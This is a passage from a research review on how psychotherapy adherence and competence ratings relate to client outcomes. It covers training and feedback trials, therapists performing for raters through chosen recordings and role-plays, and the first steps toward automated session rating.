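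Clients whose therapy had more variable technique scores improved more. This variation correlated at 0.41 with symptom reduction and at 0.32 with clients' own estimates of how much they had benefited. After allowing for differences between therapists, it explained 10% to 11% of the variance in outcomes. It still predicted both outcomes when the researchers controlled for the alliance and the average technique score. The average score had no significant relation with either outcome.

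Owen and Hilsenroth interpret the scatter as flexibility. They may be right, but the measure is crude. With three scores and a fitted line, the scatter depends entirely on how far the ninth session's score is from the line between the other two. A therapist's score might depart from that line because the client needed something different, a relative of the client had died, or the therapist was inexperienced and unsure what to do. The models also did not include the length of the therapy, which was open-ended.

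The evidence of adjustment is better for some of the same clients. Those who were cold and distant or had low self-esteem discussed their relationship with the therapist more in early sessions, and later improved in these respects. This is consistent with therapists noticing a need and meeting it, but without a comparison group, the improvement could have other causes.

Correcting for unreliability by averaging over several sessions treats the variation between them as error, but Owen and Hilsenroth treat it as flexibility, a possible skill. If they are right, averaging removes from the score some of what makes the therapy work, so a more reliable score could be less useful. They suggest defining competence as the ability to guide such changes with tact and good timing.

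Experiments on outcome monitoring support the general idea. Clients regularly fill in questionnaires, and a system warns the therapist when someone isn't improving as expected. Boswell, Constantino and colleagues (2024), in *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training*, describe convincing evidence that this feedback improves outcomes, with larger effects for clients who are off track. The feedback lets therapists respond to a client's lack of progress, which an observer of a single session may not be able to see.

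A weakness of the responsiveness argument is that it can explain almost any disappointing correlation. It allows a positive correlation to be read as evidence that the technique works, and a zero or negative one as evidence that therapists use the technique more with patients who need it more. To test the argument, researchers have to measure patients' need independently, before the therapist responds to it, or randomly vary the amount of technique.

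### More technique when the alliance is strained

Therapists can also make a client's difficulties worse by how they respond to them. Castonguay and colleagues noticed this while trying to explain an unexpected result. They rated one session, between the fourth and the seventh, for each of 30 clients in the Minnesota trial. Coders counted how often the therapist linked one part of the client's experience to another, as in "When you think of yourself as a failure, you become depressed." Such links are central to cognitive therapy, but clients whose therapists made more of them were more depressed at the end of treatment, according to an interviewer's ratings (r = 0.44).

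The researchers then read the 15 sessions that contained the most links. In six, the alliance was better than average and the clients joined in examining their thoughts. In the other nine, the alliance was worse than average, and the clients disagreed with the therapist's explanation or avoided the tasks. The therapists reacted by pressing the cognitive model harder.

One woman had seen her husband driving with another woman. She was very upset and wanted to talk about it, but her therapist kept fitting her account into a scheme in which situations lead to thoughts and thoughts lead to emotions, and attributed her sadness and rage to her thoughts about his unfaithfulness. When she said that her feelings were justified and tried again to describe what had happened, the therapist returned to the scheme. In two other sessions, therapists treated the client's hostility or reluctance to talk as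 a further symptom of distorted thinking.

A rater counting cognitive techniques would have rated these sessions highly, though a good competence rater should not, because the CTRS has items for understanding and collaboration. The therapists may still have been following the manual, since Castonguay and colleagues note that Beck's 1979 book tells therapists to respond to opposition to the treatment by challenging the client's distorted views of it.

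The transcripts are vivid, but the statistical evidence that rigid adherence does harm is weaker than the usual summary suggests. The link between technique and depression was significant on only one of three outcome measures, and there was no sign of it halfway through treatment. Once the researchers controlled for the alliance, the link was no longer significant (p = 0.09). They also tested directly whether technique did more harm when the alliance was poor, and that result was not significant either (p = 0.13). With only 30 clients, the study could easily have missed a real effect, and it could also have found a spurious one.

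Time order is a problem here too. Feeley and colleagues, who used patients from the same trial, point out that the alliance ratings came from the fourth session or later, after some clients had already started to improve. Clients who weren't getting better may have lost faith in the therapy, and their therapists may have tried harder for the same reason. The strained alliance and the extra technique would then both result from a failing treatment.

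The two analyses of the Minnesota trial appear to conflict. In one, more technique in the second session goes with later improvement, but the alliance does not. In the other, more technique a few sessions later goes with more depression, and the alliance predicts improvement on every measure at the end of treatment. Both can be right because they counted different techniques, which a single adherence total would add together. Setting an agenda and working on a specific problem may be useful in the first week, while repeatedly telling a client that her thoughts cause her distress may not be useful at any stage.

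If mishandled strains do cause some of the harm, teaching therapists to repair them should improve clients' outcomes, but the evidence is mixed. A meta-analysis cited by Boswell and colleagues found no significant overall effect of such training on outcomes, though the training was associated with better outcomes in CBT-oriented treatments than in psychodynamic ones.

### Whether the techniques matter

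The alternative to all these explanations is that most of the rated techniques make little difference. The psychotherapy researchers Zac Imel and Bruce Wampold argued in 2008 that if a specific ingredient is critical to a treatment's success, therapists who deliver it more faithfully should have better outcomes. With adult patients, they mostly don't. Boswell and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in outcomes between therapies that followed a manual and those that did not.

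Neither finding is decisive. If manuals add useful techniques but make therapists somewhat less flexible, the gain and the loss could cancel out. Responsiveness, curved relations and restricted range would also produce weak correlations, so collecting more such correlations won't show which explanation is right.

Studies that rate sessions before measuring change are more informative, and their positive results for depression count against the view that technique makes no difference at all. Concrete techniques predicted later improvement in two samples of depressed patients, and competence predicted it in Barber and colleagues' psychodynamic study and Strunk and colleagues' study of cognitive therapy. *Teacher Competence in Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy for Depression* describes another positive result, from 69 depressed patients treated by 18 therapists, and reports that competence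 correlated at 0.28 with outcome in the five depression studies that Webb and colleagues pooled. All the samples are small, however, and client motivation could still explain some of the results.

For adherence totals, the best explanation of the weak correlations is probably the simplest one, that adherence has little effect on outcome. Correcting for measurement error barely changes the correlation, and early improvement would tend to inflate it. Responsiveness could still be hiding a benefit, but anyone who relies on that explanation needs evidence that therapists gave more technique to the clients who needed it.

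The clearest way to separate the explanations is to randomly assign therapists to an intervention that raises their scores and see whether their clients do better. Random assignment breaks the link between ratings and client difficulty, so neither responsiveness nor an easy caseload can distort the comparison. *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence* describes such a trial by Weck and colleagues, in which feedback raised trainees' competence scores on the CTRS but did not further reduce their clients' depression or improve the alliance.

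This favours the plain alternative, but one trial can't rule out a modest benefit. If competence causes better outcomes, with a correlation of 0.25, and feedback raises competence by half a standard deviation, clients would improve by an extra eighth of a standard deviation. A trial would need about 1,000 clients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement.

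## Training experiments: what changes when therapists are taught to a scale

Few researchers have deliberately raised therapists' scores and then checked what else changed. The best-known attempt is the Vanderbilt II study, in which a Vanderbilt University team taught 16 experienced psychologists and psychiatrists a new treatment from a manual. In this treatment, time-limited dynamic psychotherapy, the therapist looks for a self-defeating pattern in the patient's relationships and works on it as it shows up between the two of them in the session.

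### The Vanderbilt II study

Each therapist treated two patients in their usual way, spent a year in training, and then treated two more with the new method. They trained in groups of four for two hours a week, starting with lectures and the manual and moving on to recordings of a practice case that each therapist was treating. In each pair of patients, one seemed well suited to dynamic therapy and the other less so, which kept the caseloads about equally difficult before and after training. Raters who didn't know whether a session came from before or after training scored the third session of each treatment for adherence. They also coded how therapist and patient treated each other from moment to moment.

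*Effects of Training in Time-Limited Dynamic Psychotherapy* (Henry, Strupp and colleagues, 1993) reports that therapists followed the manual more closely after training. They asked more open-ended questions, paid more attention to feelings expressed in the session, and explored their relationship with the patient more. But some interpersonal ratings got worse. Negative exchanges increased, and so did "complex communications", remarks that send two messages at once, such as a compliment that contains a criticism. Henry and colleagues concluded that dictating what therapists do may alter other parts of therapy "in unexpected and even counterproductive ways".

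A second paper with the same main title, by Henry, Schacht and colleagues (1993), breaks the results down by therapist and trainer. The average adherence score rose from 113 to 153, or 1.85 standard deviations. Most of the increase came from the eight therapists taught by one trainer. Their average rose from 113 to 181, while the other trainer's group rose from 113 to 125. The two trainers had written the manual together and taught the same curriculum, so a member of the team listened to 40 hours of training sessions to look for an explanation.

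The more successful trainer treated the therapists as novices. He stopped the tape to ask what they had been thinking, set them specific tasks, and told them exactly which of their remarks were good. His colleague treated them as fellow experts and discussed the patient in broader terms. Precise, directive feedback may well be the best way to raise an adherence score, but the two trainers may also have differed in many ways that nobody recorded.

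### Self-critical therapists

Before the training, the therapists filled in a questionnaire about how they treat themselves at their worst. Four of the 16 described themselves as self-blaming and self-controlling, and these four adhered most closely to the manual. Henry and colleagues suggest that such people watch their own behaviour closely and fear disapproval, which makes them good at doing what a trainer wants. In the team's earlier research, therapists who were hostile towards themselves had more harmful exchanges with patients. If the same trait produces high adherence and worse relationships with patients, adherence could be unrelated to outcome even if the techniques work.

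How these therapists treated themselves explains their deterioration better than how closely they followed the manual. Complex communications rose by about nine on average among the four self-blaming therapists, and almost as much among five others who described themselves as self-rejecting. Those five adhered no more closely than the remaining seven, whose complex communications fell slightly. The data therefore don't show that following the manual made the therapists worse, and with groups of four, five and seven people, even the explanation based on self-treatment is shaky.

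The therapists also became more active after training, which accounts for part of the deterioration. Across the whole group, the number of complex communications rose, but their share of what was said did not. Henry and colleagues still consider the rise clinically important because their earlier work suggested that even a few such remarks can do damage.

The study had no untrained comparison group. It compared each therapist with their own earlier work, so it couldn't separate the effects of training from anything else that changed over more than a year, including how the therapists felt about being recorded. The training probably caused the large rise in adherence, since the rise appeared mainly under one trainer, but it is less certain that the training caused the worse exchanges.

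### Patients' outcomes after the Vanderbilt training

Bein, Anderson and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Training in Time-Limited Dynamic Psychotherapy*, compared the 32 patients treated before training with the 32 treated after it. They had predicted that training would improve outcomes, especially for patients who seemed less suited to dynamic therapy. Neither prediction held at the end of treatment. A year later, the patients treated after training did better on a measure of dependence on other people, but the less suitable patients still hadn't gained more than the others.

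The researchers also reviewed all 32 treatments that followed the training and judged that most of the therapists had not reached basic competence, even though adherence had risen by nearly two standard deviations. This makes the result hard to interpret. Perhaps closer adherence doesn't help patients, or perhaps the therapists learned the visible techniques without learning when to use them, in which case the study never tested the therapy at its best.

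The comparison was also small. With 32 patients in each phase, a simple test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.7 standard deviations, a remarkable gain for already experienced therapists. Vanderbilt II gives good reason to doubt that higher adherence automatically improves outcomes, but it doesn't show that training from a manual harms patients, since outcomes were about as good after the training as before.

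### Workshops in motivational interviewing

MI researchers can check whether clients talk differently after their therapist's training. In *A small study of training in motivational interviewing*, Miller and Mount (2001) gave 22 counsellors a workshop and coded recordings of their sessions before and after it. The 15 who completed the study reported large gains in skill, but the recordings showed smaller gains. Their clients also didn't respond in the ways the researchers associated with better outcomes.

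Miller, Yahne and colleagues (2004), in *A Randomized Trial of Methods to Help Clinicians Learn Motivational Interviewing*, report that after a workshop for counsellors who worked with people on probation, recommended responses had risen by 47% and the ratio of reflections to questions by 76%. The counsellors would still have scored better on a fidelity scale, even though they used discouraged responses as often as before and did just as much of the talking. They write that the training had "sprinkled some reflective-listening salt atop a polyglot stew". The counsellors left the workshop believing they were proficient and less interested in further training. The researchers offered them up to six free consultations, but the median number attended was zero.

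In the larger trial, Miller and colleagues randomly assigned 140 addiction clinicians to five kinds of training. Everyone received a book and a set of videos, and one group received nothing else for the first few months. The other four groups attended a two-day workshop, and three of them then received feedback, coaching or both. Feedback was a written report comparing the clinician's coded scores with target levels. Coaching was up to six half-hour phone calls with an expert, each including some rehearsal. The table gives the average rating for MI spirit on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers considered 5 proficient.

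| Training | Before | Day after workshop | Four months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book and videos only | 3.65 | No workshop yet | 4.13 |
| Workshop | 3.29 | 4.57 | 4.14 |
| Workshop and feedback | 3.82 | 5.00 | 5.13 |
| Workshop and coaching | 3.79 | 4.76 | 5.04 |
| Workshop, feedback and coaching | 3.65 | 5.04 | 5.44 |

The workshop-only group scored well at first and then declined, though the sessions on the day after the workshop were with actors and the later ones were with real clients. Feedback alone was enough to keep clinicians' average score above the proficiency mark. But clients' speech improved significantly only when clinicians had both feedback and coaching, with more change talk and less resistance than before the training.

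This suggests that clinicians can maintain a good score with a score report, but need someone to practise with before their clients respond differently. The evidence is weak. The result for clients comes from only 18 clinicians, and a significant change in one group doesn't show that it did better than the others. Across all six measures of skill, the four workshop groups didn't differ significantly. Clinicians also chose which session to send in, and a quarter sent no usable recording at four months. The researchers didn't measure drinking or drug use, and change talk is a poor substitute for either.

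A later trial found a clearer effect on the other person in the conversation. Its 88 therapists attended either a traditional MI workshop or one based on deliberate practice, meaning repeated rehearsal with expert feedback. Four months later, they interviewed people who were ambivalent about making a change. *Learning to Manage Resistance and Ambivalence* (Norouzian, 2023) reports that in the traditional group, therapists who had already been good at responding to resistance met less of it and made fewer errors. Therapists in the practice group did well on both measures whatever their initial skill. Norouzian cites several studies linking resistance to worse outcomes, including more worry a year after CBT for severe anxiety. But the trial used test interviews, so it can't show whether the training improved anyone's treatment.

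### Written feedback on competence scores

*Effects of competence feedback on therapist competence and patient outcome* (Weck, Junga and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct test of teaching to a scale. The researchers randomly assigned 67 trainees in Germany to receive feedback on their CTRS scores or not, while the trainees treated 114 patients for major depression with 20 sessions of CBT. The feedback group's scores rose, but their patients' depression fell no further than in the control group.

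Trainees in the feedback group received a written report after five of each patient's sessions. Weck, Junga and colleagues (2023) describe these reports in *Effects of Competence Feedback on Psychotherapy Trainees' Self-Perceived Competence*. Each of the 14 items in the German version of the scale got a tick for a score above 4 and an exclamation mark for a score of 4 or less. From the second report onwards, trainees also got a smiley for every point they had gained, a close human equivalent of the reward used in AI training.

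The reports also contained written suggestions. In the example Weck and colleagues give, a trainee was advised to cut off unproductive discussion sooner, such as the patient's lament about her mother, to leave enough time for homework. That may be good advice, but following it would also raise the scores for pacing and homework whether or not the patient needed to talk about her mother.

How much the trainees improved is somewhat uncertain. According to *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence*, the raters who scored the sessions also provided the feedback and knew which trainees were in which group. They may have scored the feedback group higher because they expected it to improve. Trainees' ratings of their own competence also rose with feedback, from 3.45 to 3.91 out of 6, and hardly rose without it. But the trainees knew what the feedback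 reports had praised, which may have influenced their ratings. Their general confidence as therapists also rose more with feedback, but the difference between the groups was not significant, so the only clear gain was in the skills on the scale.

The null result for patients is limited evidence. Both groups had regular supervision, so the trial tested what score reports add to ordinary training. With 63 patients in one group and 51 in the other, a simple comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more. Weck and colleagues also found that, near the end of therapy, higher competence predicted lower depression. This correlation supports the view that competence helps patients but doesn't establish it. Early in therapy, more severe depression predicted higher competence ratings, perhaps because trainees worked harder with patients who were worse off.

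### Consultation with and without recordings

If reviewing recordings improves therapy, therapists who play their sessions to an expert should get better results than therapists who only describe them. A Canadian trial tested this with cognitive processing therapy, a 12-session treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). *A randomized controlled dismantling trial of post-workshop consultation strategies* (Stirman, Shields and colleagues, 2013) describes the design. After a two-day workshop, clinicians received six months of weekly group phone calls with an expert, the same calls with time set aside to play and discuss parts of their recorded sessions, or no consultation.

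The researchers predicted that adherence and competence would be highest in the group that reviewed recordings. They also expected higher scores to go with better outcomes, partly because competence in the first session had correlated at 0.79 with patients' improvement in a pilot study. The reported significance level implies that the pilot had only about eight patients.

Monson and colleagues (2018) found that patients improved significantly more when their clinicians had the ordinary consultation calls than when they had no consultation. Calls that included reviewing recordings gave no such advantage. *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy* (Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues, 2025) puts the difference between the recordings group and the no-consultation group close to zero. Monson and colleagues suggested that playing the recordings took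 up time the group would otherwise have spent discussing cases. This is plausible, because up to eight clinicians shared each one-hour call.

In this trial, therapists' descriptions of their sessions seem to have been good enough for an expert to help their patients, even though such descriptions are very unreliable for rating therapists' skill. The trial doesn't show that recordings are useless, because an expert with an hour for each clinician could listen to them and still have time to discuss the case. The group that discussed recordings also didn't do so simply to raise a score.

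### Supervision in general

Schreyer and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of supervision and pooled the 13 controlled trials with usable data. The table gives the average benefit in standard deviations. "Passive control" mostly means no supervision, and "another form" means a different kind of supervision.

| Outcome | All comparisons | Against a passive control | Against another form |
|---|---|---|---|
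| Therapist's competence | 0.47 | 0.95 (significant) | 0.12 |
| Alliance | 0.52 | 1.12 (significant) | 0.05 |
| Reduction in patient's symptoms | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

Supervision seems to improve therapists a good deal compared with none. The average benefit for patients is smaller, at 0.28, and narrowly missed significance, which is roughly what we would expect from the correlational studies. If competence caused outcomes with a correlation of 0.17, raising it by 0.95 standard deviations would reduce symptoms by about 0.16 standard deviations. The pooled result is compatible with that benefit, a larger one, or none. Part of any benefit may also be unrelated to competence ratings, because a supervisor can notice that a patient is getting worse or that the treatment is wrong for them.

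Schreyer and colleagues rate the certainty of all three results as very low. The trials covered different disorders and methods, and the competence results combined observers' ratings with knowledge tests and therapists' self-ratings. One trial randomly chose which patients therapists would discuss in supervision, so therapists could apply what they learned to patients in the comparison group, which would hide a real benefit.

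The kind of supervision made little difference, although many trials compared nearly identical methods, such as live and delayed video supervision. A trial by Bambling and colleagues compared more distinct approaches, one focused on the therapist's skills and the other on the process between therapist and client. Both improved the alliance compared with no supervision. Therapists' adherence was unrelated to the alliance or to the reduction in symptoms, so supervision probably didn't improve the alliance by raising adherence. In a trial by Martino and colleagues, supervision designed for motivational interviewing produced no more adherence than usual supervision, and had only a small effect on patients' reported substance use.

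The best evidence that training can improve both ratings and patient outcomes therefore comes from pooled trials of fairly ordinary supervision, and even there the benefit to patients is uncertain. Trials that focused on therapists' scores have done more to raise those scores than to help patients.

### Feedback on clients' own progress

Progress feedback, which draws on clients' own questionnaires, shows therapists whether a client is getting better or worse. Weck and colleagues' trainees could not learn this from a competence report, though they could learn that they had managed time badly. Progress feedback doesn't show a therapist what to do when a client is getting worse. The therapist can repair the relationship, change technique or refer the client elsewhere, and gains nothing by performing a technique for its own sake.

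Progress feedback has stronger evidence than competence feedback. In a British trial, it also narrowed the gap between more and less effective therapists. But results across trials range from very positive to slightly negative, and *Exploring therapist characteristics as potential moderators of the effects of client feedback* (2023) notes that researchers know little about which factors influence its effect. Researchers have mostly tested the two kinds of feedback in separate trials, so differences between the samples could explain some of progress feedback's apparent advantage.

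Progress scores can also be distorted. In several trials, the only outcome measure was the questionnaire that supplied the feedback. A client who knows that her therapist will read her answers may report feeling better to be polite or to avoid an awkward conversation, and her score will improve without any change in her symptoms. To find out whether she is better, researchers need a separate measure that her therapist never sees.

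## Comparisons of assessed and ordinary practice: whether therapists perform for raters

Therapists can distort session ratings. They usually know when they are being recorded, and they often choose which recording the rater hears. Suppose a trainee's CTRS score rises from 32 to 41 during a course. She may have become a better therapist, but her score could also have risen because she tried harder knowing someone would listen, submitted the best of a dozen recordings, or learned to set agendas and ask for feedback because raters give points for them.

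Rating a session that a therapist didn't expect anyone to rate would show whether she had only been trying harder for the raters. Drawing the session at random from all her recordings would remove the effect of choosing which one to submit. Neither check would catch habits she had picked up to score well on the scale, because she would have them in every session. The only way to detect those is to see whether her clients do better. In the Vanderbilt II study, clients were doing no better by the end of treatment, despite the therapists' higher scores.

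### The same clinicians with actors and with real clients

Courses and trials often have therapists treat an actor, called a standardised patient, so that every therapist faces the same case. If therapists work differently to impress assessors, their scores with actors might be a poor guide to their scores with clients. Several research groups have rated the same clinicians with both actors and clients.

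| Clinicians | What raters scored | Correlation between actor and client sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 MI trainees (Decker and colleagues, 2013) | Adherence and competence | 0.05 to 0.27 |
| 189 MI therapists (Imel and colleagues, 2014) | Adherence | 0.04 to 0.75, average 0.40 |
| 105 addiction clinicians (Miller and colleagues) | Six measures of MI skill | 0.14 to 0.26 |
| 88 CBT trainees on a London course | CTS-R total | 0.17 before training, 0.31 at the end |

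Decker and colleagues also found that therapists often reached an adequate standard in one kind of session but not the other. However, *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* cites a study in which role-plays and real sessions gave comparable results for adherence to CBT.

Despite these low correlations, a session with an actor may predict a session with a real client about as well as a session with another client would. Therapists accounted for 12% of the variance in Goldberg and colleagues' data, which implies that two sessions by the same therapist would correlate at only about 0.12, or probably somewhat more once the therapist has finished training.

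A correlation is also the wrong test of whether therapists perform for raters, because performing would change their average scores. On the London course, average scores with actors and with patients differed by less than a point at every stage.

Real clients vary more than actors do, which accounts for some of the disagreement between role-play and patient-session scores. Imel and colleagues found that differences between clients explained much less of the variation in adherence when the clients were actors. In London, markers judged that between 7% and 26% of the patient sessions involved a complex patient, depending on the stage of training, but only one of the role-plays did. However, allowing for complexity raised the correlation between the two sets of scores at the end of training only from 0.31 to 0.35. Unreliable marking doesn't explain the low correlation either. Pairs of course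 markers agreed well, with ICCs of 0.81 for role-plays and 0.93 for patient sessions, and correcting for their disagreements raises the correlation only from 0.31 to 0.36.

The London trainees gained about nine points over the course, whether the markers assessed them with actors or with patients. But trainees' gains with actors were almost uncorrelated with their gains with patients (r = −0.06). The course could therefore use either method to see that its teaching was working, but not to identify with much confidence which trainees had benefited.

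### Vets who scored higher with actors

The clearest difference in averages comes from a study of cattle vets. Bard et al. (2023), in *Clinician motivational interviewing skills in ‘simulated’ and ‘real-life’ consultations differ*, compared simulated and real consultations by 36 Swedish vets who advised farmers on preventing disease in their herds. Half of the vets were trained in motivational interviewing (MI). Each vet did three role-plays with an actor by phone and recorded consultations on real farms.

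| MITI measure | With actors | With farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership (1–5) | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Cultivating change talk (1–5) | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Empathy (1–5) | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Seeking collaboration (times per 20 minutes) | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Simple reflections (times per 20 minutes) | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| Affirmations (times per 20 minutes) | 1.8 | 2.5 |

Bard et al. suggest that role-play reminds clinicians that someone is assessing how they communicate. They cite research in which doctors exaggerated their empathy in simulated consultations and police officers role-playing interviews spelled things out more "elaborately, exaggeratedly or explicitly". The vets showed less empathy and partnership with real farmers than in role-play, which fits this explanation. But they also offered real farmers more simple reflections and affirmations, which doesn't fit, because a vet trying to score well would presumably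 have offered more of these in the role-play.

The two settings also differed in many other ways. The role-plays took place by phone and dealt with one health problem, and the actors had instructions to be ambivalent at first, which gives someone practising MI many chances to use it. On the farm, a vet might have to discuss several problems while looking at the animals. Most importantly, the vets knew that coders would hear both sets of recordings. Like all the studies in the earlier table, this one compares two kinds of observed work, so none of them shows what clinicians do when they expect no one to listen.

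Scores with actors still contained useful information about the vets. Of the 18 trained vets, 13 stayed in the same skill group on farm visits, when about six would have done so by chance. Bard et al. emphasise that only five of all 36 vets changed group, but this overstates the agreement, because the 18 untrained vets formed a single group and the researchers set lower thresholds for the farm visits to spread out the trained vets.

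The vets who did best with actors also heard about 1.5 times as much change talk from real farmers as untrained vets did. But their farmers' share of change talk was no higher, so this may be another case of more talk about change overall.

### Chosen recordings and missing ones

Trainees on the London course choose which patient sessions to submit for rating, and they have good reason to care about the choice because the course leads to professional accreditation. The course introduced role-plays partly because some trainees were avoiding handing in recordings. At the end of training, more trainees reached the pass mark on their submitted recordings than in the role-play. This could be because trainees submitted their better sessions, but it could also be because of exam nerves or because the role-play was too hard to do well in 30 minutes.

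In other cases, selection is part of the design. Miller and colleagues asked clinicians in their MI trial to send a session that showed their best performance. This is a reasonable way to find out what clinicians have learned, but it probably overstates the quality of care an ordinary client gets.

Choosing which recording to submit could make the difference between failing and passing. As a rough example, suppose a trainee's sessions average 32 on the CTS-R, with a standard deviation of 4, and she has eight recordings to choose from. If her scores follow a bell curve, the best of the eight would on average be 1.42 standard deviations above her mean, or nearly 38, which is above the pass mark of 36. If the course picked one of the eight at random, she would usually fail.

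She can gain that much only if she knows which recording is best. In general,

expected gain from choosing = r × 1.42 × standard deviation

where r is the correlation between her opinion of her sessions and the rater's. If r is 0.2, she gains about one point instead of nearly six. The obvious test is to rate the sessions that therapists choose alongside a random draw from the same caseloads, but such comparisons seem to be very rare, so the real size of the effect is unknown.

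Missing recordings can also distort the results. In Miller and colleagues' trial, 76% of clinicians sent a usable recording after four months, 54% after eight and 45% after a year, despite reminders and payments of $40 or $50. Those who stopped had been about as skilled at the start as those who continued. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out that some stopped because their skills had since declined.

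In London, the 51 trainees who came back for a role-play a year after the course had averaged 38.9 at the end of training, compared with 36.1 for the 37 who didn't. Of those 37, 16 had life events such as maternity leave or a move abroad, and 15 couldn't make the date, so their absence doesn't imply that they were avoiding the assessment. It still biases the follow-up average upwards, because the missing trainees were weaker on average.

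### Therapists' ratings of their own sessions

How well therapists can choose their best work depends on how well they judge it, and most of the evidence suggests they judge it poorly. Beckman, Lindqvist and colleagues (2022), in *Correspondence between practitioners' self-assessment and independent motivational interviewing treatment integrity ratings*, followed 134 employees of Swedish institutions for troubled young people and adults with addictions. The employees recorded motivational interviewing conversations and rated their own skill after each one. At the start of the study, the correlations between their ratings and trained coders' scores were mostly close to zero.

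Half of the employees then had six monthly phone sessions in which a supervisor went through the coders' scores with them. The rest had their usual group supervision. The detailed scores didn't teach people to judge themselves better. After a year, correlations on the nine measures ranged from −0.32 to 0.29 with score feedback and from 0.08 to 0.70 without it. The apparent advantage of group supervision is doubtful, since only 62 people remained in this analysis and the two groups' accuracy didn't change at significantly different rates. Beckman and colleagues point out that no one showed the employees their own ratings next to the coders', which might have worked better.

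Self-ratings in Miller and colleagues' trial were slightly more informative. Before training, clinicians who felt proficient in MI had somewhat higher ratings for MI spirit (r = 0.21). But those who agreed they were good listeners used a smaller percentage of complex reflections (r = −0.24).

Therapists tend to overrate their own work. *Correspondence of motivational enhancement treatment integrity ratings among therapists, supervisors, and observers* reports that therapists and their supervisors rated the therapists' work more favourably than observers did. All three agreed reasonably well on whether several basic techniques had occurred. Therapists seem better at reporting what they did than how well they did it, though their accuracy about what they did also depends on the technique. In one comparison, therapists' reports matched observers' fairly well for family therapy methods (ICC of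 0.66) but hardly at all for MI and CBT methods (0.06).

These results make it less likely that a trainee can deliberately choose a recording that will score well, but they don't rule it out. They mostly compare different therapists, whereas a trainee only has to rank her own sessions. She may easily spot the one in which the client had done his homework and there was time for everything. She may also sincerely think that session is representative, in which case her submission is biased even though she isn't trying to deceive anyone.

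### Drift after training

Therapists may also drift back to old habits once nobody checks their work. Follow-up scores seem to show little drift. The trained clinicians in Miller and colleagues' trial averaged 5.0 out of 7 for MI spirit both four months and a year after the workshop. The London trainees who returned for a role-play a year after the course scored 39.1, almost the same as at the end of it.

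But the checking hadn't really stopped. The clinicians in the MI trial knew that an expert would score each recording they sent, and all of them were getting feedback by the end of the year. Both studies show that participants could still meet the standard when asked to, but not whether they met it in routine practice. Schwalbe and colleagues (2014) reviewed 21 studies of MI training and concluded that trainees need three or four coaching sessions to sustain their skills.

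Beckman and colleagues describe a summary of addiction trials in which clinicians delivered their standard therapy. The clinicians often overestimated how much time they spent on evidence-based methods. Components of those methods appeared in fewer than 5% of sessions, while chat unrelated to treatment was among the more common things raters heard. The clinicians presumably knew they were being recorded, so recording alone evidently doesn't make people perform for raters.

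### How much evidence there is of gaming

None of these studies documents a therapist deliberately gaming a rating. They show that therapists have reasons and opportunities to do so, and that scores are sometimes higher in a test than at work. It is reasonable to infer that therapists perform for raters, because people in most jobs behave a little better when their boss is watching, but the studies don't show how large the effect is. The reports of exaggerated behaviour that Bard et al. cite come from medicine and policing.

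### Safeguards and what they cost

Researchers can prevent therapists from choosing which sessions are rated by recording every session and selecting the sample themselves. In *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder*, the therapists didn't know which sessions the raters would score. The researchers selected 68 sessions, 12.5% of the total, so any of about 540 sessions could have been rated. If therapists try harder in all of them, every client in the trial benefits, but the results are less informative about ordinary clinics.

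*Evaluating 20-session augmented depression therapy for complex depression (ADepT+) versus usual care*, a trial protocol, calls for four randomly selected recordings per therapist, each of a different client so that one easy case doesn't decide the score. Two people rate each recording. To keep this affordable, the raters are the trial's own therapists and supervisors, who rate their colleagues' sessions but not their own.

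Random selection can only choose among sessions that were recorded. *Assessing treatment fidelity and contamination in a cluster randomised controlled trial* describes a diabetes trial in which nurses used MI and CBT skills. The researchers planned to select two recordings at random for each patient. Of the 154 patients with suitable recordings, 78 had only one or two, so the raters used those without random selection. The usable recordings covered 13.1% of all treatment sessions.

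The raters in that trial didn't know which patients were in the treatment group. Blinding stops raters from giving higher marks to therapists they expect to do well, but it doesn't affect which sessions they are given to rate, and it is hard to maintain. In Miller and colleagues' trial, the coders could tell which sessions came straight after the workshop because the clients were actors. Raters may need to be checked too. In the same trial, a second coder rescored a random 20% of the recordings, and the coders didn't know which ones.

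The most direct way to learn how clinicians behave when they don't expect to be rated is to send them an actor without telling them. In *Training and Validation of Incognito Standardized Patients for Assessing Oncology Fellows’ Performance*, Shirazi, Emami and Yakhforoshha (2021) prepared actors to assess how cancer doctors break bad news. Actors can probably be convincing enough for therapy too. In *Can Psychotherapy Trainees Distinguish Standardized Patients From Real Patients?*, 28 trainees watched video clips and rated real patients and actors with two days' training as equally authentic.

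An undercover actor would find it harder to keep up the pretence through a course of CBT, which may take 20 sessions, than through the single consultation needed to break bad news. The actor would have to invent a believable history, do homework and recover at a plausible rate. The therapist would also spend those hours on someone who isn't ill. Undercover actors are therefore practical mainly for first appointments, which can't show how a therapist handles a treatment that has stopped working.

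## Automated ratings of human therapy sessions

Therapists can choose their best recording to be rated only because human raters have time for so few. Software could rate every session at little cost, which would let researchers study thousands of clients instead of dozens. The usefulness of these ratings depends on how closely they match human ratings and how strongly human ratings correlate with clients getting better.

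### From human codes to language models

To rate a spoken therapy session automatically, one program transcribes the recording, another identifies who is speaking, and a model rates the transcript. Transcription still produces many errors. *Development and validation of large language model rating scales* (Eberhardt, Vehlen and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic transcripts of 342 German therapy sessions with human ones and found about 27 errors per hundred words. Most sentences kept their meaning, though, with an average similarity of 0.90 out of 1.

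The earliest rating software relied on words and short phrases. *Automated quality assessment of cognitive behavioral therapy sessions* describes how researchers trained statistical classifiers on human-coded sessions to learn which phrases went with which codes. Later, neural networks used more of the context. By 2022, Flemotomos and colleagues had used them to score motivational interviewing sessions, and Creed and colleagues had published a plan to give community therapists automated feedback on their CBT.

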